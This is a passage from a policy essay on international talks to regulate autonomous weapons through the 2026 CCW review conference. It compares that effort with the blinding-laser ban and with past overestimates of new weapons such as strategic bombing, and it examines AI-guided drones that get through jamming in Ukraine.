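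In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under them, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not binding. States could all accept them partly because they left open how much control a person must keep over an attack. Many governments wanted more, but the next review conference ended in December 2021 without binding controls, as Klare reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* (2022).

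Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions on such matters are not binding. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States voted for it and Russia voted against.

A month earlier, the CCW parties had told the expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted by Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. The word "instrument" was usefully vague, since it can mean either a treaty or a list of recommendations. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as governments commented. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) describes a September 2025 session at which delegates were still debating new wording for the text's first part, on what counts as an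 autonomous weapon.

The group had to finish by September 4, 2026. That day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats were unsure the group would succeed. It adopted its final report by consensus, as the chair later told a meeting recorded in a United Nations transcript. The elements left the legal nature of any instrument open. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, thought the United States and Russia had weakened them.

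In October the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution calling for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* gives the vote as 163 to 5. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution, but that one asked for less, mainly a report on states' views.

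### The Seventh Review Conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, and was due to end on November 20. Governments arrived with very different plans:

- **A treaty within about a year.** Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. A plan led by Ireland would have given negotiators 25 days in 2027 to draft a protocol.
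- **A treaty within two years.** The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.
- **Negotiations with the legal form left open.** Britain, France and Germany supported this, according to a campaigner quoted in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.
- **Guidelines.** The United States proposed five years of talks on a non-binding agreement.

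Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the role of observers, who included the European Union and campaign groups. It wanted them to speak only at the end of the session, and no other state backed this demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Delegates spent much of the week in closed informal talks.

Negotiators announced a deal on November 21. The expert group will "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, citing Politico). But the word "elaborate" does not rule one out, because the UN has used the same verb when asking committees to draft treaties.

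All accounts name Russia as the main objector, but they differ on who else resisted. One diplomat told the news agency AFP that only a single delegation actively opposed a process focused on negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other governments were behind Russia, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules.

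France's and Germany's positions are less clear. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a blog post summarizing the Guardian, reported that on October 22 both joined 50 states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate. A month later the Guardian listed them among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Politico instead reported that France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany wanted an "international instrument". Both probably wanted negotiations to begin soon and were willing to decide later whether the rules would be binding.

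Counts of the treaty's supporters range from about 70 to 163 because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots says more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, and it counted more than 95 that spoke for a treaty during the conference. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the group's worldwide count as 130. The 163 votes in New York are the weakest evidence of what governments would sign, because voting for a resolution doesn't commit them to anything.

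Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, since Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. She told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, called the conference a missed opportunity and said it "regrets" the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty, Anews reported.

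Their assessments differed because Nakamitsu was comparing the deal with no deal, which had looked likely on Friday night, while the Red Cross was comparing it with what it had asked for. The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group can now work on an instrument itself rather than a list of elements. But the group must still decide by consensus, so any government that resisted a treaty in 2026 will be able to block one in 2028.

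Supporters could instead negotiate in the General Assembly, or among themselves. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. That may be true when the governments involved want a treaty. The cluster munitions treaty was negotiated quickly partly because the United States, Russia and China stayed out of it.

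### The objectors' case

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing law is sufficient. An army must already distinguish soldiers from civilians and take feasible precautions to protect civilians, whatever weapon it uses. It must not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. If a commander sends an autonomous drone into a crowded market to kill one soldier, he breaks the law just as he would by shelling the market.

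For a harder case than the market, suppose a commander orders a drone to search 50 square kilometers of farmland for artillery over six hours. Civilians may move in and out during that time, and he will not know where the drone is when it attacks. The objectors would say he must judge this risk before launch and cancel the mission if it is too great. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) stresses this uncertainty, which makes it hard to judge whether the harm would be excessive. The ICRC therefore wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

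The objectors are right that the law applies to autonomous weapons. But general rules work badly when each army decides for itself how much uncertainty is acceptable. A treaty could limit the area or time in which a weapon operates, and those limits would be easier to apply.

Another argument is that autonomy may reduce civilian harm. The United States made it in a 2018 paper for the expert group. A weapon could deactivate itself if it found no lawful target, and software could help it hit the right target. A robot can also approach a suspicious car without anyone having to fire in self-defense. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* reports that supporters also say autonomous weapons could react faster than people and make fewer mistakes.

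Whether this is true depends on the weapon. A system that shoots down incoming missiles over the sea almost certainly saves lives. A drone that picks out fighters in a town has to recognize who is surrendering, who is wounded and who is just carrying a shovel. The argument works well against a ban on every autonomous weapon, but most campaigners no longer want one. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asks for a protocol that prohibits some systems and regulates others.

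Greater accuracy would also not satisfy people who think a machine should never decide to kill a person. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, said in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that better technology cannot fix this objection. Governments that accept her view might give up anti-personnel autonomous weapons even if these made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

The objectors also want flexibility. The United States would largely let each state set its own controls, with international guidelines that governments could revise. A definition written in 2027 might cover a useful defensive weapon or miss a dangerous one that nobody had thought of. The states most likely to obey a treaty might also lose an advantage to those that ignored it.

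Flexibility is probably the most important of these arguments. If existing law already prohibited everything a new protocol would, a law-abiding state would lose little by joining. A draft that AFP saw in the final hours of the conference proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly have written down the existing law on autonomous weapons, but even this proposal failed. The draft allowed for additional rules where appropriate, so an objector could reasonably see it as a first step toward limits. But a state that objected for this reason would be protecting its freedom of action, and would therefore be conceding that existing law permits some things that new limits might prohibit.

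### What the United States requires of itself

The main American control is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not define which levels are appropriate.

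Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before troops receive them. They check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests and that operators can understand it. Some systems are exempt, including those that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks while a person supervises. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

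The directive shows that the department takes the risk of failure seriously. But it does not prohibit any class of autonomous weapon, and a later secretary can change it without other countries' agreement. Russia and China cannot tell how strictly the reviewers apply it. The directive therefore gives them no reason to hold back, whereas a treaty might.

The directive is also fairly easy to weaken. It is not a statute, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could waive its requirements. In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Stanciuc. The command will probably press for more autonomous weapons.

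### Why lasers and autonomous weapons ended differently

The talks on lasers and on autonomous weapons both took place in the CCW and needed consensus, so the consensus rule alone cannot explain why the laser talks succeeded and the autonomous weapons talks have not. The table compares the two at the moment of decision.

| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Autonomous weapons, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived value | Low among Pentagon leaders, though some officers wanted the weapon | High, and rising |
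| Substitutes | Guns, missiles and, less reliably, dazzlers | Piloted drones for many tasks; few for stopping missiles or working through jamming |
| Clarity of definition | Fairly clear: lasers specifically designed to blind permanently | Disputed: a function that many kinds of weapon can have |
| Deployment at the time | Prototypes and small orders, with no widespread use | Defensive systems long in service; the extent of newer uses disputed |
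| Number of producers | Few | Many, possibly including armed groups |
| Verification | No inspections, but mass blinding would leave similar injuries | No agreed method; a strike may look the same with or without a human decision |
| Great-power stance | The United States opposed a ban until September 1995, then supported a narrow one | The United States and Russia oppose binding rules; China is ambiguous |

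In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with those against blinding lasers, land mines and cluster munitions. They argued that the campaign had copied the strategy of the other three without adapting it to a different problem. The laser model fits badly, they explained, because autonomy is a function rather than a type of weapon, and engineers can add it to a drone, a tank or a ship. Armies also stand to gain much more from autonomy than they did from blinding lasers.

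The negotiators of the blinding laser ban distinguished blinding weapons from rangefinders by what their designers built them to do. That test works less well for a drone designed to fly with or without a remote pilot. Its makers could honestly say they designed it for remote control, and a software update could then let it choose its own targets.

Rosert and Sauer recommended that campaigners demand human control over the use of force instead of a ban on a category of weapon. They also advised relying more on human dignity and less on the claim that autonomous weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians, since software may improve. They questioned whether the CCW was the right forum.

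Current demands follow much of this advice, including the Red Cross's mix of prohibitions and restrictions. Supporters still failed to get a treaty mandate in 2026, so a badly chosen model was not the only obstacle. The lack of a clear definition alone probably did not stop states from agreeing to negotiate, since they had agreed on elements by consensus in the September text two months earlier. But they may have accepted that text only because it was not binding, and a treaty would force them to settle what it left vague.

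The lack of verification does not explain much on its own either, because states agreed to the laser protocol without inspectors. It matters more for autonomous weapons because a government that expects them to be valuable has more to fear from a rival who cheats. Similarly, the number of producers matters because South Korea, Turkey, Israel and others now have industries to protect, and under the consensus rule any of them could block a treaty even if the United States and Russia came to support one.

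Great-power opposition is part of what needs explaining. The United States also opposed the laser ban at first, but it could give up blinding lasers and keep its guns, missiles and rangefinders. An army that gave up autonomous attack drones in 2026 could keep its remotely piloted ones, but an enemy might stop those by jamming their radio links. Perceived value and the lack of good substitutes therefore seem to best explain the different outcomes.

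This supports the view that states give up only weapons they value little, but two cases with at least seven differences between them cannot prove it. The CCW also often fails to reach agreement. The Guardian reported that it had passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That overlooks the 2003 protocol on explosives left behind after a war, although the protocol could be seen as a rule about clearing up rather than about weapons. In 2011 the CCW also failed to agree on cluster munitions, which nobody expected to decide the balance of power. Relations among the great powers were also far worse in 2026 than in 1995. Russia spent much of the week arguing over observers, and campaigners suspected that it wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

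Ukraine is the hardest case to explain by military value alone. It depends heavily on drones and has strong reasons to want ones that keep working when Russia jams them. Yet the Guardian listed it, along with China and Iran, among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. These governments may have expected Russia to block any treaty, so that supporting one carried little risk. They may also have expected a protocol to leave their own weapons unrestricted, as the laser protocol did with rangefinders. In that case, a state's general opinion of autonomous weapons would be a poor guide to which limits it might accept.

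## The view that AI's military value is overestimated

Perceived military value helped block a treaty in Geneva, but people have badly misjudged new weapons before, as General Kenney did with weather control. Strategic bombing, the bombing of cities and industry far behind the front, is a fuller test because many governments believed it could win wars, several of them tried to ban it, and investigators later measured its effects.

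### Douhet and Baldwin

Giulio Douhet, an Italian officer, published *The Command of the Air* in 1921. He thought that defense against bombers was futile and that a country should therefore rely on an air force that could attack the enemy's cities. A book review published by the RAF quotes his claim that such a force could "break up the whole social structure of the enemy in less than a week".

Douhet expected bombing to end wars mainly by causing panic. In a passage quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, he imagined news of a bombed city spreading to other cities that expected to be next. Officials would lose control, production would stop, and the people would rise up and demand an end to the war. He was predicting how civilians would behave as much as what aircraft could do, and the raids of the First World War had been too small to test his prediction.

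Stanley Baldwin, a former and future British prime minister, expressed a similar view in the House of Commons on November 10, 1932, saying, "The bomber will always get through" (Hansard 1932). He reasoned that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a large town might have to search a hundred cubic miles of sky, possibly full of cloud and fog. He knew of no expert in Europe who thought this could be done. He concluded that the only defense was to kill more women and children more quickly than the enemy did.

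Politicians who accepted Baldwin's forecast disagreed about how to respond to it. Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) describes a later debate in which Baldwin used the forecast to argue that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while the Labour opposition used it to argue that air armaments were futile. Baldwin had originally been speaking about disarmament, but supporters of air power also borrowed the phrase to promote the bomber as a war-winning weapon, according to the introduction to *The Air Threat*, a reprint of the speech.

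### The attempts to ban bombing

The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons ran for only five years, partly because governments expected more accurate airships soon. In 1907 most of the leading powers let it lapse and accepted only a rule against bombarding undefended towns. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an airplane, in a war against Turkey, and by 1918 all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities.

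In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted rules that would have prohibited bombing to terrorize civilians, but governments never adopted them. The last big attempt before the Second World War came at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 to 1934, where the United States proposed abolishing all bombers.

Fear of the bomber produced much of the support for these later proposals. Baldwin himself told the Commons that air forces ought to be abolished if possible, and he called the fear of air attack the greatest cause of the world's insecurity. Proposals to scrap every bomber in the world depended on the belief that bombers were a serious threat.

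But the same fear made a ban hard to accept. Delegates worried that a country could turn its airliners into bombers, and Baldwin thought that abolishing air forces would achieve little unless states could also control civil aviation. This worry depended on the forecast that bombing could break a society in a week, because one state that cheated might then win the war before others could respond. A few converted airliners would not have mattered much if bombing were a minor weapon. In the terms of the game described earlier, the forecast lowered S, the payoff to a state that holds back alone, so far that no realistic inspection could make the risk acceptable.

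Baldwin also doubted that any promise would survive a war. A man with his back to the wall will use whatever weapon he has, he said, and armies had already done so with gas. He dismissed narrower rules too, arguing that smaller aircraft would only lead scientists to invent smaller and more powerful bombs, and that a ban on bombing civilians could not hold while cities contained arms factories. Scharre and Lamberth partly agree with him, since they think limits on bombing collapsed because they were difficult to keep in practice during war.

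The conference had other problems. Germany wanted equal rights to arm and walked out in October 1933, after Hitler came to power. Britain wanted to keep using bombers to police its empire. A more modest view of the bomber would not have solved either problem, so the ban's failure cannot be blamed on the forecast alone. But the forecast did make agreement even harder to reach, and it was wrong about the war that followed.

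### How the forecast failed

British attitudes changed within a few years. In March 1936 a member of Parliament asked Baldwin, by then prime minister again, about his claim. Baldwin replied that "valuable progress" had been made against air attack but would not say what it was, according to Hansard's *Air Defence*.

The progress was radar, which came out of an equally bad forecast. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes how rumors of a German "death ray" led the British Air Ministry to ask the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could destroy things. He thought this unlikely and suggested using them to detect aircraft instead. With radar, Britain no longer had to search Baldwin's hundred cubic miles by eye and ear, and in 1940 it could send fighters toward approaching bombers. Military Times' *The Command of the Air by Giulio Douhet* points out that the bombing of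 London that winter killed thousands of people but broke neither the city's morale nor its infrastructure.

Germany was a harder test, because the Allies dropped far more bombs on it. In November 1944 the US government set up the Strategic Bombing Survey to find out what the bombing had achieved. Its staff visited several hundred bombed plants, cities and other sites and questioned nearly all the surviving German leaders. Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987) reprints its summary report on Europe.

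In the air war in Europe, the Allies dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs and lost nearly 160,000 airmen. In Germany the bombing killed at least 305,000 people, by the Survey's estimate, and left 7.5 million homeless. Morale fell, and most Germans would have voted to end the war if they could have, but they lived in a police state and kept going to work. The raids on Hamburg in 1943 came closest to what Douhet had described. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that a series of such attacks might bring a rapid end to the war, but no later raid on a German city had the same effect.

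Production figures show how badly the early campaigns missed their aim:

| Target | Before the main attacks | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft accepted by the German air force | 15,596 in 1942 | 39,807 in 1944 |
| Ball bearings at Schweinfurt | Pre-raid level | 35 percent in September 1943; full recovery by autumn 1944 |
| Synthetic oil | 316,000 tons a month | 17,000 tons in September 1944 |
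| Railway freight | About 900,000 cars a week in August 1944 | 214,000 in early March 1945 |

Aircraft production rose by more than 150 percent during the bombing because Germany had started with so much spare capacity. Many factories ran only one shift, and industry had recruited few women. The raids damaged buildings more than the machine tools inside them, so managers could move the machines and resume production. American planners were right that Germany needed ball bearings, and half of its supply came from around Schweinfurt. But the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in one raid there in October 1943 and did not return for four months. The Survey found no evidence that the ball-bearing campaign had any measurable effect on essential war production.

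Bombing worked much better in 1944, once long-range fighters could escort the bombers and destroy the German planes that came up to meet them. Attacks on oil left tanks and aircraft without fuel. Even then, success against the Leuna plant, the largest maker of synthetic oil, took 22 attacks and more than 18,000 tons of bombs over a year, because thousands of workers kept repairing it. The Survey judged that the attack on railways and canals finally disorganized the German economy.

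The Survey concluded that Allied air power "was decisive in the war in Western Europe". Military officers and soldiers made up most of its staff, and the American air force had an interest in that conclusion. Still, the report describes too many failures to read as promotion. It uses "decisive" more loosely than Douhet would have. The Allies had always planned to win by invading, and air power made the invasion possible. The Survey thought that Germany would have had to stop fighting within a few months even if its armies had still been in the field, but nobody can check this, because Allied and Soviet armies overran the country first.

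Britain devoted 40 to 50 percent of its war production to its air forces. The summary does not estimate what the same factories might have achieved with more ships, tanks or escort aircraft, so it shows that bombing did great damage but not that it was the best use of that production.

Douhet and Baldwin were therefore wrong about how quickly bombing would work and how civilians would respond, but right that air power would matter enormously. Their forecast also became more accurate with time. In September 1945, the Survey warned about atomic bombs carried by missiles that could cross oceans. Within two decades, an attack could destroy a society in less than a week, and no defense could reliably stop it. Governments did not agree on detailed rules for bombing targets on land until 1977, in an addition to the Geneva Conventions, and the United States and Britain declared on signing that the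 new rules did not cover nuclear weapons.

### Two later disappointments

In the late 1950s the US Army reorganized its infantry and airborne divisions for atomic battle, which no one had yet fought. Each of these "Pentomic" divisions had five "battle groups" instead of three regiments. The groups were meant to spread out so that one atomic weapon could not destroy a division, then come together quickly to attack. In practice a commander had trouble controlling five scattered groups at once, and the divisions were too weak for a long conventional war. The Army abandoned the design in the early 1960s.

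The historian Andrew Bacevich argues in *The Pentomic Era* (1986) that the Army was also trying to stay relevant while President Eisenhower favored the Air Force and its bombers. Nuclear weapons were decisive, or close to it, but the Army could learn very little from that about how to fight with them. Likewise, an official who correctly believes that AI will transform power could still be wrong about almost every use of it he pays for.

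After the 1991 Gulf War, many American officials and writers spoke of a "revolution in military affairs" in which sensors, guided weapons and computer networks would let a small force see the whole battlefield and destroy whatever it saw. At first the wars after 2001 seemed to confirm this. American air power and local allies drove the Taliban from Kabul in weeks, and in 2003 a smaller force than the one used in 1991 reached Baghdad in about three weeks. Then insurgents in both countries hid among civilians, and American troops spent years looking for people whom satellites could not identify. American troops withdrew from Iraq in 2011 but returned in 2014, and the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

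People who believed in the revolution can fairly say that they promised victory over armies and the technology delivered it. Critics can reply that governments fight wars for political ends, and that easy early victories encouraged leaders to start wars they could not finish. Both points matter for AI, because software may be excellent at finding tanks and still help little in the war a country has to fight.

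### Why the failures are not a base rate

The list above can't show what share of forecasts about weapons were exaggerated. To find that base rate, a historian would need a fair sample of all such forecasts, including the dull ones that came true. The list consists of cases like the bomber and the Pentomic division, which writers remember because they make good stories.

Suppose a historian knows of 12 important new weapons that planners greatly overrated. Those 12 would be 80 percent of the total if planners made 15 forecasts about such weapons, which would justify heavy skepticism about AI's military value, but only 6 percent if they made 200. Finding a thirteenth failure would not help much, because the historian still would not know how many forecasts there were. The historian might learn more by taking every forecast from the military journals of a few chosen years and scoring them all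 by the same rule.

Such a study would also find weapons that were underestimated. In 1914 a British infantry battalion of about a thousand men had two machine guns, far fewer than it would want within a few months. The novelist H. G. Wells wrote in 1901 that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking. Navies took submarines more seriously, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial submarine fleet, according to Ding and Dafoe. But most naval officers expected submarines to fight warships, and the German campaign against merchant shipping surprised them. Few armies expected small, cheap drones to matter as much as they have in Ukraine.

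Between the world wars, planners exaggerated what bombers would do to cities, while many admirals underestimated aircraft at sea and still treated the battleship as the main weapon and the aircraft carrier as its support. In December 1941, planes from Japanese carriers crippled the American battleships at Pearl Harbor. Two days later, land-based Japanese bombers sank two large British warships off Malaya, and Japan lost only four of the bombers, according to the Survey's report on the Pacific.

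How accurate a forecast seems also depends on when someone checks it. Baldwin's forecast looked reasonable in 1932, wrong in 1940 and disturbingly accurate by 1960. A judgment in 2026 about whether AI has disappointed may look just as premature.

Planners also have a reason to err on the high side, because underrating a rival's new weapon may lose them a war, while overrating it wastes money. High estimates of AI may therefore be a sensible precaution, though rivals can reason the same way.

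### Skill, data and judgment

Skeptics can find a general reason to expect AI to disappoint in *Military Power* (2004), where the American political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that how armies use their forces explains victory better than their technology does. By 1918 European armies had learned to survive modern firepower by dispersing, using cover, moving in small groups and coordinating infantry with artillery. Biddle calls this the "modern system". Armies that master it present few easy targets to new weapons, while those that don't suffer more as weapons improve.

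In July 1944, for example, the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had. The Germans defended in depth, and the attack gained a few miles with heavy losses. In 1991 Iraq had dug its tanks in badly and posted too few lookouts, which left them exposed to American technology. Aschenbrenner used that war to show what a technological lead of decades can do, but if Biddle is right, the same lead would have achieved much less against a skilled army.

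Biddle's theory deals mainly with land battles and covers little of cyber attack or submarine warfare. Its distinction between technology and skill may also be less clear for AI than for a tank, because software that plans movements and coordinates artillery would itself improve how an army uses its forces. A poorly trained army might buy some of the skill it lacks, although it would still need officers willing to follow good advice.

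In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue that AI should make good data and human judgment more valuable. They treat AI as a way of lowering the cost of prediction. When the price of something falls, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper coffee raises the demand for milk. Prediction likewise needs data to work from and a person to judge what matters.

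AI is well suited to managing an army's parts warehouse, because the army has years of records and a clear aim, which is to avoid running out. It is poorly suited to deciding whether to attack a neighboring country, because such wars are rare, enemies hide and lie, and leaders disagree about what they would risk. Goldfarb and Lindsay use the term "premature automation" for a case between these extremes, in which the aim seems clear but the data are poor. For example, a drone told to attack enemy trucks has a simple goal but may fail because the enemy has painted its trucks to look like ambulances.

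If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, AI will also give enemies new things to attack. Rather than shoot down drones, an opponent could corrupt the data they are trained on or confuse the officials who set their goals. This is a good reason to expect smaller gains from AI in war than in business. The argument is weaker for newer AI that can propose plans and compare their consequences. Those tasks overlap with what Goldfarb and Lindsay leave to people, although somebody would still have to decide what the war is for.

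### A slow and broad transformation

Ding and Dafoe compare AI with electricity rather than with a weapon. They call electricity a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, spreads to many uses and depends on other inventions that people develop around it. They argue that such technologies raise military power through many modest uses and through the factories that supply the army, but only after a long delay, and that forecasters tend to miss these effects.

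Nineteenth-century writers mostly expected electrical weapons. One publication predicted in 1896 that destructive rays would revolutionize war, and in 1911 a magazine imagined waves of electricity burning everything for hundreds of miles. Militaries instead used electricity for searchlights, telegraphs, motors, gun controls and radio. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did much to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

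The effect on factories may have been even larger. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent by 1919. Mass production then became central to both world wars. Britain had 154 military aircraft when it entered the First World War, and four years later its factories were making 30,000 a year.

These changes took decades because the new technology needed engineers, repair crews, spare parts and changes to the chain of command. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet had wireless sets by 1900, but Germany did not equip its whole air force with radio until 1938. Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows the same schedule from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s.

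They acknowledge that the date is a rough analogy from one case, and they cite evidence that new technologies now raise productivity sooner than before. AI has also reached real operations quickly, within months in the case of Project Maven. But their theory would predict early use. Navies used radio in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 and 1905, long before it had changed most of what armed forces did.

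They expect AI's eventual effect to be profound, so their theory gives little support to anyone who thinks AI will never matter much. They also reject the common idea that civilian technologies spread easily and leave armies more equal. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and sent orders the Germans could read. The Germans won and took some 100,000 prisoners. Russia's armed forces had promoted electrification for years, but the country had few electrical firms and engineers to draw on. By contrast, Russia kept fairly close to Britain in submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills.

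So a government that accepts this view has good reason to train engineers and build up its AI industry, but little reason to treat a short delay, or giving up one military use of AI, as a disaster. Slow change would also give governments time to learn which uses are dangerous, although armed forces may come to depend on those uses in the meantime.

### If AI can do research

People who expect AI to be decisive reply that AI able to do research could itself do much of the work that engineers had to do for electricity, such as designing motors, rearranging factories and working out how a fleet should use radio. They argue that this would shorten the delay on which the comparison depends. Aschenbrenner relies on this route to a decisive strategic advantage, and no earlier general-purpose technology offers a real precedent for it.

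How much AI would shorten the delay depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a technology takes 40 years to have its full military effect, 20 for invention and 20 for building, training and reorganizing. If AI makes invention ten times faster, the total falls to 22 years, and even instant invention would leave 20. To reach five years, AI would also have to greatly speed up building, training and reorganizing, perhaps by running automated factories or simulating exercises.

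Some of that other half has little to do with knowledge. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers did not want headquarters to be able to give them orders at sea. More research would not have persuaded them. According to a study cited by Ding and Dafoe, full integration required the First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson. An armed force that is losing a war, or is afraid of losing one, may change its habits much faster than the peacetime Navy did.

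## What AI has done in Ukraine and Gaza

Ukraine has had strong reasons to change how it fights since Russia invaded in 2022, and no earlier war involved drones on such a scale. In Gaza, and then in the American war with Iran in 2026, air forces used software to help choose what to bomb. People who cite these wars as evidence about AI often credit AI with what drones did, or mistake a high rate of strikes for victory.

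If a Ukrainian pilot steers a drone by radio into a Russian truck, AI plays no part in the hit. If the Russians jam the radio 300 meters short of the truck and software flies the drone the rest of the way, the hit depends on AI, although AI's military value is smaller if a cable between pilot and drone would have worked as well. Destroying a thousand trucks may not move the front line, and the front line can move without ending the war.

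In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small drones but no infantry. People rather than AI steered the machines, by remote control, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

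### How a drone gets through jamming

Much of the fighting relies on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small and cheap aircraft that usually carry explosives and crash into their targets. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and steers by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals, so the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200 to 300 meters. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour takes about 11 seconds to cross the last 300 meters, when steering matters most.

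Machine vision, software that interprets images, can take over for this last stretch:

1. The pilot flies toward the enemy and finds a target on the video.
2. While still outside the jammer's range, the pilot flips a switch, and the software draws a box around the target.
3. One program finds the same object in each new image. Another uses its position in the image to steer the drone toward it.
4. The drone crosses the jammed area without needing its radio.

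The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module for this that costs about $50 to $100. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a pilot locked onto a moving car, let go of the control stick and watched the drone fly to it. The software controls the drone for about the last 500 meters. Bondar found that other systems locked on from an average of one kilometer in combat, and from two in ideal conditions. One popular system has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it passes through a jammed area.

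The guidance helps even where nobody is jamming. The pilot's video can lag by two or three seconds, and a truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour travels about 33 meters in two seconds. Hills and buildings can also block the radio signal.

A person still chooses the drone's target, so it is not an autonomous weapon as defined earlier. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, is working on drones that would meet the definition, because they would search a zone and attack what they find without any contact with a pilot.

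### What the hit rates measure

Bondar's interviewees estimated that drone strikes succeed about 10 to 20 percent of the time without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. People from several military organizations and companies agreed on these figures, but the figures don't come from a trial, and companies that make such systems have a reason to overstate their benefits.

The software helps ordinary pilots more than experts. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed in 30 to 50 percent of missions without it. Taking the middle of each range, guidance would multiply an ordinary pilot's success rate by five and an expert's by slightly less than two. The software is still very useful to an army short of experts, since soldiers can learn the automated functions in a day or less.

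If the higher figure counts only flights in which the pilot had already locked on to a target, it also omits drones that crashed or were shot down on the way. Nor does every hit destroy its target, because the guided drones Bondar describes usually reached the tank or trench but could not reliably strike a tank's weakest point. Still, in the interviewees' experience, an attack that used to take eight or nine drones now often takes one or two.

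Some people claim far more than even a fivefold improvement. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective". He also described his drones as "just sort of calculators", which is a more accurate description of their guidance.

### How much of the drone war is AI

Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, three former Pentagon officials, estimate in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (mid-2026) that drones cause 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the frontline area. Schmidt (2025), who chaired the US commission on AI, wrote with a co-author that Ukrainian drones accounted for 80 percent of Russian casualties and 90 percent of destroyed Russian armored vehicles. He discloses that he invests in companies that supply drones to Ukraine, but his casualty figure falls within the range of the first estimate.

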